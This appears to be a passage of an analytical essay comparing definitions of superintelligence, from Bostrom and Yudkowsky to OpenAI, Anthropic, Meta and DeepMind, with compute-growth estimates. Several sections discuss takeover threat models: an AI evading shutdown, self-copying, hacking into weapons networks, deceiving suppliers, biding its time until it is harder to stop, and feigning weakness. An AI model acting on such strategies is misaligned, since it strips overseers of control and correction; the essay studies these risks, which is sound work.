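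A longer example comes from a debate about whether people would have time to prevent a catastrophe. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that it is easy to imagine a malevolent, "universally empowered" doomsday computer that no one can tamper with or switch off, and that the solution is not to build one. Blake Richards and three co-authors argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would want to preserve humanity because it would depend on people for energy and computer chips, much as people depend on plants for oxygen. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was asked in 2016 about AI causing human extinction and suggested that people would notice and turn the computers off.

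Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, combine these remarks into a single argument and reply to it. As they reconstruct it, humanity would pass at least five checkpoints before a superintelligence could threaten it, and could intervene at each one. People would have to build the system, give up control of the resources it runs on, automate the whole economy, give it access to weapons of mass destruction, and fail to switch it off in time.

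Swoboda and colleagues think the decision whether to build a superintelligence is the most promising of these, but they doubt that people would make it well. Developers might not recognise a dangerous system in advance, because new abilities can appear unexpectedly and researchers still understand little of how their models work. Even if some did, competition might stop them from cooperating. No leading AI laboratory joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for in 2023. How much this shows about later decisions is debatable, but the whole reply depends on human ignorance and rivalry rather than on anything a superintelligence could do.

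The replies about the other checkpoints start from Bostrom's definition, which covers virtually all domains of interest and therefore includes planning, persuasion and manipulation. Swoboda and colleagues infer that a superintelligence would be "likely to find ways to acquire resources without human assistance". The definition partly supports this, because a system that plans far better than people will probably find ways that people have missed. But it does not imply that such ways exist in every situation. Whether they do depends on the particular obstacles.

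Swoboda and colleagues suggest that the system could make money by predicting investments and trading at high speed. People could test for this specific ability by letting a system trade with simulated money. But it only partly answers Richards and his co-authors, because the system would still have to buy electricity and chips from people, who could refuse to sell them. The trading example shows how a system might obtain resources without its developers' permission, which is easier than obtaining them without any human help. To get around a refusal to sell, the system would have to deceive its suppliers, pay them enough to ignore the risk, or replace them with machines.

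The reply is least developed at the checkpoint about a fully automated economy. Swoboda and colleagues describe how a superintelligence could manipulate existing economic and technological systems, but not how it would keep mines, chip factories and power stations running without people. It might design robots to do this, but someone would still have to build the first ones, and that delay would give people another chance to intervene. If the answer is that such an intelligent system would solve this too, the argument assumes that it will always find a way.

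**Weapons.** In their reply on weapons of mass destruction, Swoboda and colleagues do name an ability. They write that a superintelligence could find unknown flaws in the software of government and military networks and break in, so nobody would have to grant it access. Current systems can already do some of this. Genewein and colleagues cite an AI run by OpenAI in 2026 that found and confirmed nearly a thousand flaws in Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers. The flaws would let someone with limited access to a machine take control of it.

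It seems reasonable to expect a superintelligence to be extremely good at breaking into computers. Whether it could use a weapon would still depend on whether the weapon is connected to a network it can reach and whether the weapon works without people doing something by hand. The answer is probably different for a missile and for a virus in a freezer. An argument that the system would gain access to weapons relies on near-omnipotence unless it goes through these cases using evidence about hacking and weapons.

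Swoboda and colleagues give several reasons why people might be unable to switch off a superintelligence. Perhaps the best is that it might have become part of power grids, financial networks and communications, so that shutting it down would cause widespread disruption. This problem hardly depends on intelligence. Organisations often keep running old software they distrust, for example, because replacing it would interrupt their work.

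Another reason is that the system could copy itself to many places. Digital systems are easy to copy, but the copies need somewhere to run. At first, a system that needs a large data centre could run undetected in few places. That may change, because Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold each year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years. How well copying would protect a system therefore depends on how soon people try to shut it down and whether they can detect the copies.

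Swoboda and colleagues also write that a superintelligence would anticipate attempts to shut it down and take countermeasures beforehand. The anticipation follows fairly directly from superhuman planning, but they also assume that effective countermeasures would be available. A chess grandmaster in a lost position can foresee checkmate without being able to prevent it.

How much this matters depends on the conclusion. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the later checkpoints don't offer convincing protection, which only requires showing that a superintelligence might get past them. Their summary of the case for AI risk includes a stronger conclusion, that regaining control from a hostile superintelligence would be "virtually impossible". That requires the system to succeed at every checkpoint it has to pass. If there were four checkpoints and it had a 90 per cent chance at each, independently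 of the others, it would pass them all about 66 per cent of the time. With a 99 per cent chance at each, the figure would be 96 per cent.

The checkpoints are probably not independent, because a system capable enough to pass one is more likely to pass the next. The system might also be able to try again after failing, and people might face several such systems. These considerations raise the figure, but "virtually impossible" requires near-certainty at each step, and a list of things the system might do doesn't establish that. Someone who believes people would certainly fail has to give evidence about particular defences or assume that a superintelligence can always get past them.

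### God-like AI and its critics

Critics often accuse the whole field of assuming that superintelligence would be omnipotent. A critic writing for the Social Science Research Council describes the superintelligence that "AI doomers" imagine as a "quasi-magical entity". A reviewer for Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, draws on the science writer Adam Becker to compare hopes for AGI with the alchemists' search for the philosopher's stone.

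In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (Noema, December 2025), James O'Sullivan, a lecturer at University College Cork, objects on political grounds to predictions of "machine godhood" and "God-like intelligence". He argues that they help AI companies attract investment and avoid democratic oversight, because the companies can present themselves as the only ones able to protect the world from their own creation. He thinks governments meanwhile neglect people whom existing systems already harm, such as warehouse workers who have to follow an algorithm's instructions all day.

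The religious language in the essay is mostly O'Sullivan's own. He quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that the company's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and Elon Musk as saying that AI is potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Neither statement describes an omnipotent machine. O'Sullivan also discusses Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who both make more limited claims than "God-like" suggests. O'Sullivan's own definition of superintelligence, a mind that surpasses human cognition in all domains, is roughly the same as theirs.

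O'Sullivan could reply that investors and politicians respond to the general impression and don't read definitions. He may be right, and his main argument does not depend on how powerful AI will become, since a company could use a realistic danger to gain influence as well as an exaggerated one. He points out that the case for his proposals, such as giving workers a say in how algorithms manage them, is the same whether or not anyone ever builds a superintelligence. But because his argument does not depend on AI's power, his essay gives little evidence about what a superintelligence could do.

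The charge is better founded for claims about benefits. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft chapter for the collection *Computers with Salaries and Cemeteries* (Flöther, Fay and Hoffmann, 2026), quotes Altman's 2024 prediction that superintelligence would bring about "fixing the climate, establishing a space colony" and the discovery of all of physics. It also quotes the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who wrote in 2005 that ageing, illness, pollution, hunger and poverty would all end. Genewein and colleagues decline to promise concrete feats of this kind.

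The draft chapter explains why intelligence might not be enough to solve climate change. The problem persists partly because many people and governments act in their own short-term interest, so a solution has to persuade them to behave differently. It also has to be affordable, morally acceptable and ready in time, and there may be no solution that meets all these conditions. The chapter adds that even a system with the greatest possible intelligence might not help much, because nobody knows how to build one and its calculations might take too long. A more limited system that could tell relevant information from irrelevant might help more.

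A superintelligence would need a great many people to accept and carry out its plan to end poverty, but it might need only a few people to help it cause a catastrophe, knowingly or not. So someone could reasonably doubt that a superintelligence would fix the climate while still fearing that it could do enormous damage. Warnings of such damage would still need their own evidence, but they assume less power than promises to end poverty or fix the climate.

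The draft chapter also claims that discussions of alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, usually presuppose a maximally intelligent system. But Yudkowsky wrote that most alignment problems should first appear before a system becomes fully superintelligent, and that assuming a superintelligence is "usually sufficient but will rarely be necessary" for describing them. Other warnings don't involve a superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which researchers used a drug-discovery AI system to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons.

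The chapter reaches a similar view by a different argument. It argues that a system able to solve problems beyond human ability would need the freedom to set its own goals, and that some of those goals might be bad for people. Such a system would therefore raise a version of the alignment problem even if it were far from omnipotent.

Some critics also assume omnipotence. Pinker's doomsday computer is "universally empowered", so his advice not to build it has little bearing on a less powerful machine that a company might build for profit. The draft chapter also attributes to the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon the argument that a maximally intelligent system would inevitably understand human intentions and goals and so could not be misaligned. But a system could understand what people want without acting on it, just as a fraudster may understand his victim's wishes perfectly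 and still cheat him. Even if the argument worked for a maximal system, it would not cover one that was far better than people at most things but could still misunderstand them.

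## Superintelligence as more capable than all of humanity

A system with limits could still be so far ahead of people that nobody could successfully oppose it. Those who reserve the word "superintelligence" for such a system compare it with all of humanity, including companies, armies and universities. Yudkowsky makes part of this idea precise with two criteria: epistemic efficiency, which concerns a system's estimates, and instrumental efficiency, which concerns its plans.

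### Epistemic efficiency

A system is epistemically efficient relative to a person if that person can't predict which way its estimates will be wrong. A superintelligence need not know exactly how many hydrogen atoms the Sun contains, but on Yudkowsky's account, no human should be able to say beforehand that it will guess 10% too low because hydrogen atoms are light. The system could follow the same reasoning and would already have corrected its estimate.

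A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high fails this test for anyone who knows about the fault, because they can subtract two kilos and get a better figure. If the scale is unpredictably two kilos too high or too low, its owner can't correct the reading.

Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an article from an online reference work to which Yudkowsky contributed, compares an efficient AI's estimates to stock prices. A large company's share price may be badly wrong, and it may crash next month. But anyone who claims to predict 10% monthly changes reliably is almost certainly mistaken, because other traders would already have acted on the pattern. The article recommends at least as much scepticism towards anyone who claims to make better estimates than an efficient AI.

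To meet this standard, a system must be able to learn a model of the world at least as accurate as any that a person or institution uses. If physicists could consider a theory that the system was unable to represent, and that theory was sometimes right, they could predict some of the system's errors.

### Instrumental efficiency

A system is instrumentally efficient relative to people if nobody can think of a plan that would serve the system's goals better than the one it follows. Arbital's example is a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. Suppose someone predicts that it will follow plan X, which should produce a million paperclips, and a listener thinks of plan Y, which should produce two million. The listener can conclude that the AI probably won't follow X, but not that it will follow Y, because there may be a better plan that neither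 person has thought of. If the AI does follow X, she should suspect that Y has a flaw she missed, or that X will produce more paperclips than she expected.

Yudkowsky writes the rule as an inequality. A prediction that the system will follow policy π0 fails by default if people can find a policy π1 for which, as far as they can see,

E[U | π0] < E[U | π1]

Here U is the system's utility, a number for how well an outcome satisfies its goals, and E is the expected value.

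An ordinary chess player who sees a strong program give up a bishop for no apparent reason should assume that she has missed something. The Arbital article therefore counts chess programs as instrumentally efficient relative to ordinary players. The article was written when programs were weaker, and it does not extend this claim to a grandmaster with hours to think. Yudkowsky requires more of a superintelligence, which must be efficient relative to every person and every human group, in every domain.

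The rule is useful for rejecting bad stories about AI, such as one in which a hostile AI threatens its developers as soon as it can think strategically. An efficient AI would probably not make that threat, because most people can see within a minute that it would do better to keep quiet until it was harder to stop.

### How demanding efficiency is

Efficiency is much weaker than omnipotence, because it only requires a system to choose well among the options it has. The system's plan must be at least as good as the best human plan, so a tie is enough. Humanity can't outthink an efficient system, but showing that humanity couldn't defeat it takes a further argument. If the best human plan for a system to seize power from its present position has a one in a thousand chance of working, efficiency guarantees only that the system's own plan will have at least that chance.

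But efficiency requires far more than being smarter than any one person. A large manufacturer can design an airliner, which no individual could do alone. Arbital still argues that corporations are not superintelligences, because outsiders can often see what they are doing wrong. A company's share price commonly rises just after it dismisses its chief executive or abandons a policy that investors had considered a mistake for years. The investors had no way to profit from correcting the mistake, so it continued. If companies were instrumentally efficient, a government could get the best nuclear power station anyone could imagine just by writing a good enough contract.

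A commenter on the Arbital article objects that very few arguments about superintelligence rely on this standard. The safety problem and the economic value of AI don't change much when a system becomes smarter than people in every way. A reply on the same page concedes that people often assume efficiency when a weaker assumption would do, but defends efficiency as a plausible result of enough cognitive power. If a weaker assumption is often enough, finding a task at which a system is inefficient does little to show that the system is safe.

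### Yudkowsky and Soares's definition

Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares argue in *If anyone builds it, everyone dies* (2025) that a superintelligence would easily win a conflict with humanity. In a passage quoted in *Book review*, an online discussion of the book, they say they are concerned about machine intelligence that is "smarter than any living human, smarter than humanity collectively", and that they would call an AI a superintelligence "once it exceeds every human at almost every mental task".

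These phrases describe different thresholds, since a system that beats every individual, as Good's definition requires, could still lose to a large group. On the book's website, *Isn’t ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025) separates the two more carefully. Yudkowsky and Soares use "superhuman AI" for a system that is clearly better overall than the smartest individuals at solving problems and working out what is true, though it might be only slightly better and the best humans might still lead at a few tasks. A "superintelligent AI" outstrips human intelligence so vastly that individuals and real-world groups are "completely unable to compete" with it in any practically important domain. The book mostly uses the terms interchangeably, although its takeover scenario begins with AIs that are only weakly superhuman, and the website calls superintelligence "plausibly overkill" for causing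 human extinction.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, gives a similar definition. In Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, he describes a system that far surpasses human capabilities in all domains and outperforms "collective human expertise". He compares dealing with it to negotiating with a more advanced civilisation. Aguirre also sets an unusually high standard for full AGI, requiring it to match top experts at essentially every cognitive task. He asks readers to imagine the ten most competent people they know of combined into one tireless worker. Many other writers would call that worker a superintelligence, so two people could agree completely about a system's abilities but disagree about whether it was AGI or ASI.

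### Their answer about limits

Critics such as Ernest Davis object that talk of superintelligence treats intelligence as a single quantity that researchers can keep increasing. In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, another answer on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that intelligence isn't one quantity, that more computing hardware may not always produce a smarter AI, and that greater intelligence may not always bring greater power. But they see no reason why the limits should be close to human ability. Humans went to the Moon and chimpanzees did not, even though human intelligence has many limits too.

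*How smart could a superintelligence get?* supports this with a calculation about speed. A transistor can switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times. Suppose it takes a thousand transistor operations, one after another, to do the work of a single neural spike. At a billion operations per second, a machine could do the work of a million successive spikes each second. It would be 10,000 times faster than the neuron, so it could do a century of thinking in less than four days. Yudkowsky and Soares present this as a rough guide to what physics allows, not as a prediction about how many operations an exact simulation of a neuron would need.

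The calculation makes it hard to believe that human brains are near the limit for speed. It is weaker evidence about the quality of thinking, and no evidence about how soon anyone will build such a machine. The comparison with chimpanzees shows only that a large gap between two kinds of mind is possible. It is less clear that the next gap would be as one-sided, because chimpanzees did not foresee the rise of humans and could not have organised a defence.

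### Decisive strategic advantage

Inferring from a system's intelligence that it would control the world requires a claim about power. Bostrom calls the relevant power a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. An AI could hold this advantage, but so could a company or government that controls an AI.

Bostrom thought that whether the leading AI project gained a decisive advantage over its rivals would depend largely on how quickly AI went from human level to superintelligence. Suppose one project is six months ahead. If the transition takes a week, that project will have a superintelligence before its nearest rival has started the transition. If the transition takes ten years, several projects will go through it at nearly the same time, and each can use its own systems to resist the others. The leader might end up with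 the same superintelligence in both cases, but in the second it would face rivals with comparable systems.

EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that whether a technology gives its holder a decisive advantage depends on the holder's situation. A technology that would have let someone dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Dominating the world may also be much harder than destroying it, because a ruler might have to be safe from every existing and future attack.

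It can be hard to tell even in hindsight whether someone had a decisive strategic advantage. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949. It could arguably have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities and building more bombs before the Soviet Union recovered. But it had few bombs at first, and the Soviet Union had just survived an invasion in which it lost a large part of its territory and army. Historians know far more about that balance of power than anyone can know about a future conflict with AI.

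Yudkowsky and Soares's definition comes close to including this advantage. War and politics are practically important domains, so if no human group can compete with a superintelligence in any such domain, humanity would presumably lose a conflict with it. The claim that a superintelligence would defeat us is then true almost by definition, and the disagreement is about whether anyone could build one. They do argue for the claim in their book, where a chapter called "We'd Lose" explains how an AI might win. But a reader who accepts the definition without that argument has already accepted most of the conclusion. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* finds that classic analyses of AI risk depend heavily on a similar assumption, that the AIs could take over the world very easily and in many different ways.

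### "Overwhelming superintelligence"

Some people now use "superintelligence" in looser senses than this, such as for AI that is extremely good at certain coding tasks but loses focus on a long project. In response, some of those who worry about a system vastly more capable than humanity have started to call it "overwhelming superintelligence". They expect this phrase to keep its meaning because it is too clumsy for casual use. It also leaves "moderate superintelligence" available for systems that are smarter than any one person but that careful developers might still be able to control.

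Others see no need to give up the plain word "superintelligence". They argue that the established definitions already exclude calculators, Deep Blue and present AI systems, and that people who want to think clearly shouldn't change their vocabulary whenever marketing departments misuse a word. They may be right about the word's history, but their argument doesn't help much in a conversation where half the participants already use the looser sense.

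A more substantial objection is that whether a system overwhelms us depends on our defences as well as on the system. Good computer security, careful monitoring and trustworthy AI guards might contain a system that would easily defeat an unprepared society. On this view, "overwhelmingly superintelligent" wrongly treats the outcome of a contest as a property of the system alone. Supporters of the phrase reply that they want to draw attention to the contest, since people can avoid losing it either by not building such a system or by making civilisation more robust. However, they also use the phrase for a system so intelligent that humanity would have to change profoundly to resist it, for example by enhancing human intelligence or having other powerful AIs guard the whole planet. This second meaning does describe the system itself, so users of the phrase need to distinguish it from the first.

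Critics of the phrase also want a separate category for a system that is not overwhelming but could build one that is. If people can't control an overwhelming system, the only good precaution is not to create it. They may still be able to deny a less capable system the computing power it would need to build a successor, and watch what it does with the computing power it has. Whether they have months or years to do this would depend on the resources the system could obtain or steal.

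Another suggested term is "takeover-capable AI", which names the danger directly and doesn't imply that only a wholly different order of intelligence could take over. Individual people have seized control of large countries while being cleverer than those around them in only a few respects, often by persuading others that obedience was in their interest. The term also avoids comparing a system with humanity's combined intelligence, which humanity has never managed to use against a single opponent. A system might defeat the people who organised in time without being smarter than humanity collectively. This seems the clearest of the terms for discussing danger, but it doesn't indicate how intelligent the system is, so people still need some version of "superintelligence" for that.

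### Testing for efficiency

People can measure efficiency only against what they can think of themselves, so it is an open question what evidence could show that a system is efficient. Evidence against it is easy to describe. Suppose someone predicts, before each of 100 forecasts, whether the system's estimate will be too high or too low. If she were only guessing, and both errors were equally likely, she would have about one chance in 25,000 of being right at least 70 times. Being right that often would be very strong evidence that the system isn't epistemically efficient for this kind of forecast.

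Plans are harder to test, because anyone who believes a system is efficient can explain away an apparent mistake by saying the plan may have some merit that people are too limited to see. Arbital's rule allows for this explanation, which will often be right. But if someone gives it every time, no observation could count against the claim that the system is efficient.

The best reply is that people can test a system's superiority without understanding its moves, as they can in chess. In *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they couldn't predict Stockfish's moves in a game against them but could easily predict that it would win. If Stockfish lost, that prediction would be wrong. People can also test a supposed mistake by playing many games from the same position, half with the program's move and half with the move a human prefers. Researchers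 could extend this to tasks such as running a business in a simulated market, by recording the best human plan beforehand and comparing its results with the system's. If capable people with plenty of time kept failing to improve on the system in one field after another, it would be reasonable to expect them to fail in the next.

A long series of victories doesn't establish efficiency. In 2023 an American amateur, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games against a Go program that was stronger than any professional. Another program had discovered a weakness in how the Go program judged encircled groups of stones, and Pelrine learned to exploit it without a computer's help during play. Human players had lost to such programs for years without noticing the weakness. The program was superhuman by ordinary standards, but a person could see that some of its moves were blunders.

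This case also counts against an argument, from another comment on the Arbital article, that every superintelligence must be epistemically efficient. The commenter assumes that an AI will correct any bias it knows about, and that a superintelligence can predict its own remaining errors better than people can. It would then already have corrected any error that people could predict. The reasoning is valid, but a definition that requires a system to outperform people only in "virtually all" domains doesn't guarantee the second assumption, because predicting its own errors could be an exception. The Go program was much better than people at Go without being better than them at finding its own weaknesses.

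Tests of instrumental efficiency also require knowing the system's goals. According to *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, also on the book's website, two minds that are very good at predicting the world will make similar predictions, but two that are very good at steering it may aim for different outcomes. A chess program's goal is fixed, so a losing move is a bad move. If an AI with unknown goals performs badly, it may be incompetent or pursuing another goal, such as appearing weaker than it is.

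Nobody can safely run the most important test, a real conflict between an AI and all of humanity, so people have to judge its outcome from smaller trials. Hacking trials can closely resemble the hacking in a real conflict, but it is much harder to build a trial that shows how governments would respond once they realised they were under attack.

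## Superintelligence as the projected endpoint of current research

AI developers usually describe superintelligence as what their current systems might become. Erler and Müller (2025) note in *AI as IA* that some people see superintelligence as the "ultimate endpoint" of AI research, and that writers typically explain it as more of the general intelligence that humans have.

An endpoint can be either the goal of research or where its present course leads. Developers tend to combine the two. In 2023 three of OpenAI's founders called superintelligence "inherently part of the technological path we are on", so they both wanted to build it and expected it to happen anyway. Such a definition contains a forecast, which anyone who accepts the definition also has to judge.

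### How OpenAI's description has changed

In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI's founders describe superintelligence as future AI systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". This means little without a definition of AGI, and The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* points out that the founders didn't specify the term further.

"Governance of superintelligence", a 2023 OpenAI post, defines superintelligence as future AI systems dramatically more capable than even AGI. It also calls it conceivable that within ten years AI systems will exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. But thousands of copies of an expert-level system might do that much work without any copy being dramatically more capable than AGI, so the forecast could come true before any system met the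 definition.

*Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) introduces the policy proposals for the move toward superintelligence that OpenAI published in April 2026. According to gentic.news and Tiwari (2026), in *Superintelligence AI can outperform smartest humans using AI*, the proposals define superintelligence as AI that can outperform the smartest humans even when those humans use AI. This is stricter than outperforming people without AI, but how much stricter depends on which AI they may use. With an ordinary chatbot, they might do only slightly better than alone. If they may use the superintelligent system itself, it has to do better alone than with their help.

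OpenAI's latest statement, *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), calls for limits on "how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" but gives no threshold. These limits can rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. The statement treats superintelligence as a range, and society has to decide how far into it AI should go. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman calls this "a very deep question" and says the details will matter a lot, but he does not propose a number either.

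OpenAI has become more confident that superintelligence will arrive soon. In 2023 it called superintelligence by 2033 "conceivable". In *Ten years*, written a decade after the company began, Altman is "almost certain" that OpenAI will build superintelligence within another ten years. Neither text defines a threshold for superintelligence, so it is unclear how much of the change reflects better prospects and how much reflects a lower standard.

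The same difficulty affects people who disagree with OpenAI. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Shifts Attention to Superintelligence in 2025* reports that Brent Smolinski, a vice-president at IBM, called Altman's 2024 estimate of "a few thousand days" totally exaggerated. But Smolinski regards consciousness or self-awareness as a key indicator of superintelligence, and OpenAI's descriptions don't mention either, so he and Altman could both be right about the systems they have in mind.

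### Amodei, *AI 2027*, Microsoft and Meta

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI". In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he describes a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It can use a computer as a remote worker would and carry out tasks that take people days or weeks. Its developer can run millions of copies, each working perhaps ten to a hundred times faster than a person. He sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

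Amodei's description is unusually specific about speed and numbers. It doesn't require any copy to understand things that no human could, so most of the system's advantage over people would come from quantity. It also doesn't specify how well the copies would work together, and if they couldn't agree on a plan, they might achieve less than a good laboratory. In January 2025 he used a looser phrase, AI that is "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things". A system could meet that standard and still be worse at physics than the few thousand best physicists.

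*AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in 2025, describes four milestones that AI reaches during 2027, ending with superintelligence. A superhuman coder can do any programming task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. A superhuman AI researcher can do all the cognitive work of AI research as well as the best human researcher, also much faster and more cheaply. A superintelligent AI researcher is vastly better at that work than the best human, and an artificial superintelligence is much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

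All the milestones except the last concern only AI research. A system that reached the third would not meet any definition of superintelligence that requires breadth, but Kokotajlo and his co-authors care about it because it could quickly build one that did. They compare the final system with the best individual human, so their definition alone doesn't establish whether it would outperform a large organisation. They address this in the scenario by describing how many copies of the system its developers run.

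Microsoft and Meta both add an adjective to "superintelligence". Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, proposed a "humanist superintelligence" in November 2025. He wants very advanced AI that always serves people, stays within set limits and usually concentrates on particular fields, such as medical diagnosis. Most of this describes the system's purpose and how much freedom it has. By most definitions, a system that only diagnosed illness would be too narrow to qualify, however good it was. But Bostrom had already written of "domain-specific" superintelligences, and Erler and Müller count Deep Blue among them.

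Mark Zuckerberg announced in July 2025 that Meta would build "personal superintelligence" for everyone. He describes an assistant that knows its user well and helps her reach her goals, perhaps through glasses that see what she sees. He doesn't say whom it must outperform or at what, so his description leaves open whether it would be more capable than a good human assistant. He uses the phrase mainly to contrast Meta's plans with those of companies that, in his account, want to automate all valuable work centrally.

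### DeepMind's threshold

Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind give a much more exact standard, under which ASI must exceed what large groups of human experts can do on virtually all tasks. They describe such a group as tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, with the technology and textbooks available in 2010. ASI has to outperform this group reliably and take perhaps a tenth of the time or less.

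A group of 20,000 experts would put in 200,000 expert-years, and the system would have one year to do better. If an expert works 2,000 hours a year, the group's total is 400 million hours. A copy of an AI system can work all 8,760 hours of the year, so about 46,000 copies that each matched an expert in skill and speed could work the same number of hours in that year. If each copy also worked ten times faster, about 4,600 would be enough. Amodei's country of geniuses would far exceed this, since a million copies at ten times human speed would do at least ten million expert-years of work in a year.

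These figures assume that the work divides neatly among the copies. But many problems have steps that depend on earlier results, and adding copies doesn't shorten that sequence. The threshold also assumes better human coordination than real organisations manage, because Genewein and colleagues set it at the best result that people recruited from the entire human population could hypothetically achieve, whether through one brilliant individual or a group of the ideal size.

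DeepMind's test limits the human experts to 2010 technology. This keeps the human standard fixed, and Genewein and colleagues judge that it also stops the experts from building an ASI to solve the problem for them. But people opposing a real ASI would have much better tools, possibly including other advanced AI systems. A system could therefore pass the test without being overwhelmingly superior to the society around it.

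The tenfold speed requirement makes most sense for the cognitive part of a task. More than 10,000 scientists and engineers worked on the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator, which took about ten years to build. An ASI might produce a better design in a few months, but it couldn't get thousands of superconducting magnets made, installed and tested in one year unless factories and construction crews also worked far faster.

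#### The "human obsolescence" alternative

Genewein and colleagues considered and rejected another definition, under which a system is an ASI if it performs virtually the same alone as it does with a large group of humans. Chess programs have probably reached this point. In the 2000s, a person working with a chess program could often beat the program alone, but today human advice adds little or nothing to the strongest programs.

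This standard could be much harder to meet than the main one. A system might outperform 20,000 experts in 2010 conditions while people could still improve its work by spotting mistakes or suggesting problems it had overlooked. If people learned to use AI very effectively, they might keep improving its work long after it had met the main standard.

Genewein and colleagues also worry that the name "obsolescence" could be misunderstood. Even if people could no longer add any useful thinking, the system would still need them to say which results they found worthwhile, just as a perfect architect who has never spoken to a family doesn't know what sort of house they want. This seems a fair objection to the word but a weaker one to the test, which could fix the goal and measure only the work done towards it.

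#### Recognising an ASI

Nobody could run DeepMind's comparison, because each problem would take 20,000 experts a decade. Genewein and colleagues admit that their definition leads to "completely impractical benchmarks". They add that people might not recognise an ASI if they gave it only mundane tasks, since a much weaker system can write a polite email about as well as one that can redesign an economy.

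In 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, suggested a test in which researchers would give a system only what Einstein knew in the early 1900s and see whether it came up with general relativity. The test compares the system with a discovery people actually made instead of with the imaginary group of experts, and it needs no new human work. It would still be hard to run properly, because researchers would have to assemble enough text from before the discovery to train a modern model and remove every later hint. One success would also be little evidence of ability in medicine or diplomacy.

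### The growth estimate

To judge how soon AI might reach such a level, Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of "effective compute". This is the amount of computing power available, adjusted for improvements in the algorithms that use it. If a new method halves the computation needed for a task, the same machines do twice as much, and effective compute doubles. The estimate multiplies three factors:

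1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

Computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5 a year, and spending on AI hardware by a factor of about 2.5. Each year, algorithms need about a third as much computing power as the year before to reach the same performance. Genewein and colleagues multiply these three factors and round the result down to 10 times a year. They call this conservative because some researchers put the algorithmic gains alone at six times a year. They also stress that each factor is uncertain and that the errors compound.

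| Factor | Growth in one year | In three years | In ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar | 1.5 times | 3.4 times | 58 times |
| Spending on hardware | 2.5 times | 16 times | 9,500 times |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3 times | 27 times | 59,000 times |
| Effective compute, rounded | 10 times | 1,000 times | 10 billion times |

The first two factors together give growth of 3.75 times a year, which is close to a separate measurement showing that the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the last decade. If all three rates continued for ten years, developers could run more than ten billion copies of a system for each copy they can run today, which is more than one per living person.

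The three growth trends almost certainly can't all continue for a decade. A company that spent $10 billion on hardware this year and raised its spending 2.5 times annually would spend about $95 trillion ten years later, which is most of the present output of the world economy. The estimate for three years is therefore far more credible than the one for ten. But even if spending stopped growing, the other two factors would still multiply effective compute by 4.5 a year, or by more than three million over a decade.

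More computing power does not guarantee more capability. If each equal gain in capability requires ten times as much effective compute as the last, tenfold annual growth in effective compute produces only steady progress. If capability rises in proportion to effective compute, it grows exponentially. It could grow faster still if better AI speeds up the research that improves AI. Genewein and colleagues think no one can say definitively in advance which will happen.

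Even without further breakthroughs, they expect falling costs to turn the cognitive work that AI can already do into a cheap commodity. The most expensive achievements of today's systems, such as long mathematical proofs, might then cost a few dollars each. This process, which they call "Cognitive Industrialization", would change many jobs but would not necessarily produce a superintelligence by anyone's definition.

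### Four routes from AGI to ASI

The simplest route to superintelligence is to keep scaling up computing power, models and data. For the last decade, larger models trained on more data have improved fairly predictably. Developers can also run more copies of an existing model. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today's, would amount to superintelligence even if no single copy were exceptional. They think the main doubt about this route is whether companies can obtain the money, energy and chips for long enough.

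A change in methods is much harder to forecast. According to Genewein and colleagues, researchers broadly agree that current methods (training on large amounts of text, fine-tuning and letting a model reason before it answers) are not enough even for AGI. Researchers may be able to add missing abilities, such as continual learning, by extending these methods. If they need a new architecture or a new kind of hardware, an extrapolation from current systems could describe the wrong kind of system, which is a particular problem for endpoint definitions.

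ASI might also emerge from groups of AGI systems, such as a fully automated company. Human organisations need layers of management because one person can talk to only so many others, but an AI chief executive could talk to every employee. Copies of an AI can also share what each has learned. However, human groups do well partly because their members know different things, and it is an open question whether thousands of copies of one model can be diverse enough to benefit in the same way.

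#### Recursive improvement

The fourth route is recursive improvement, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. Genewein and colleagues include better chips and training methods in this, as well as the often-pictured case of a program rewriting its own code. They compare recursive improvement to genetic evolution because it changes the design itself.

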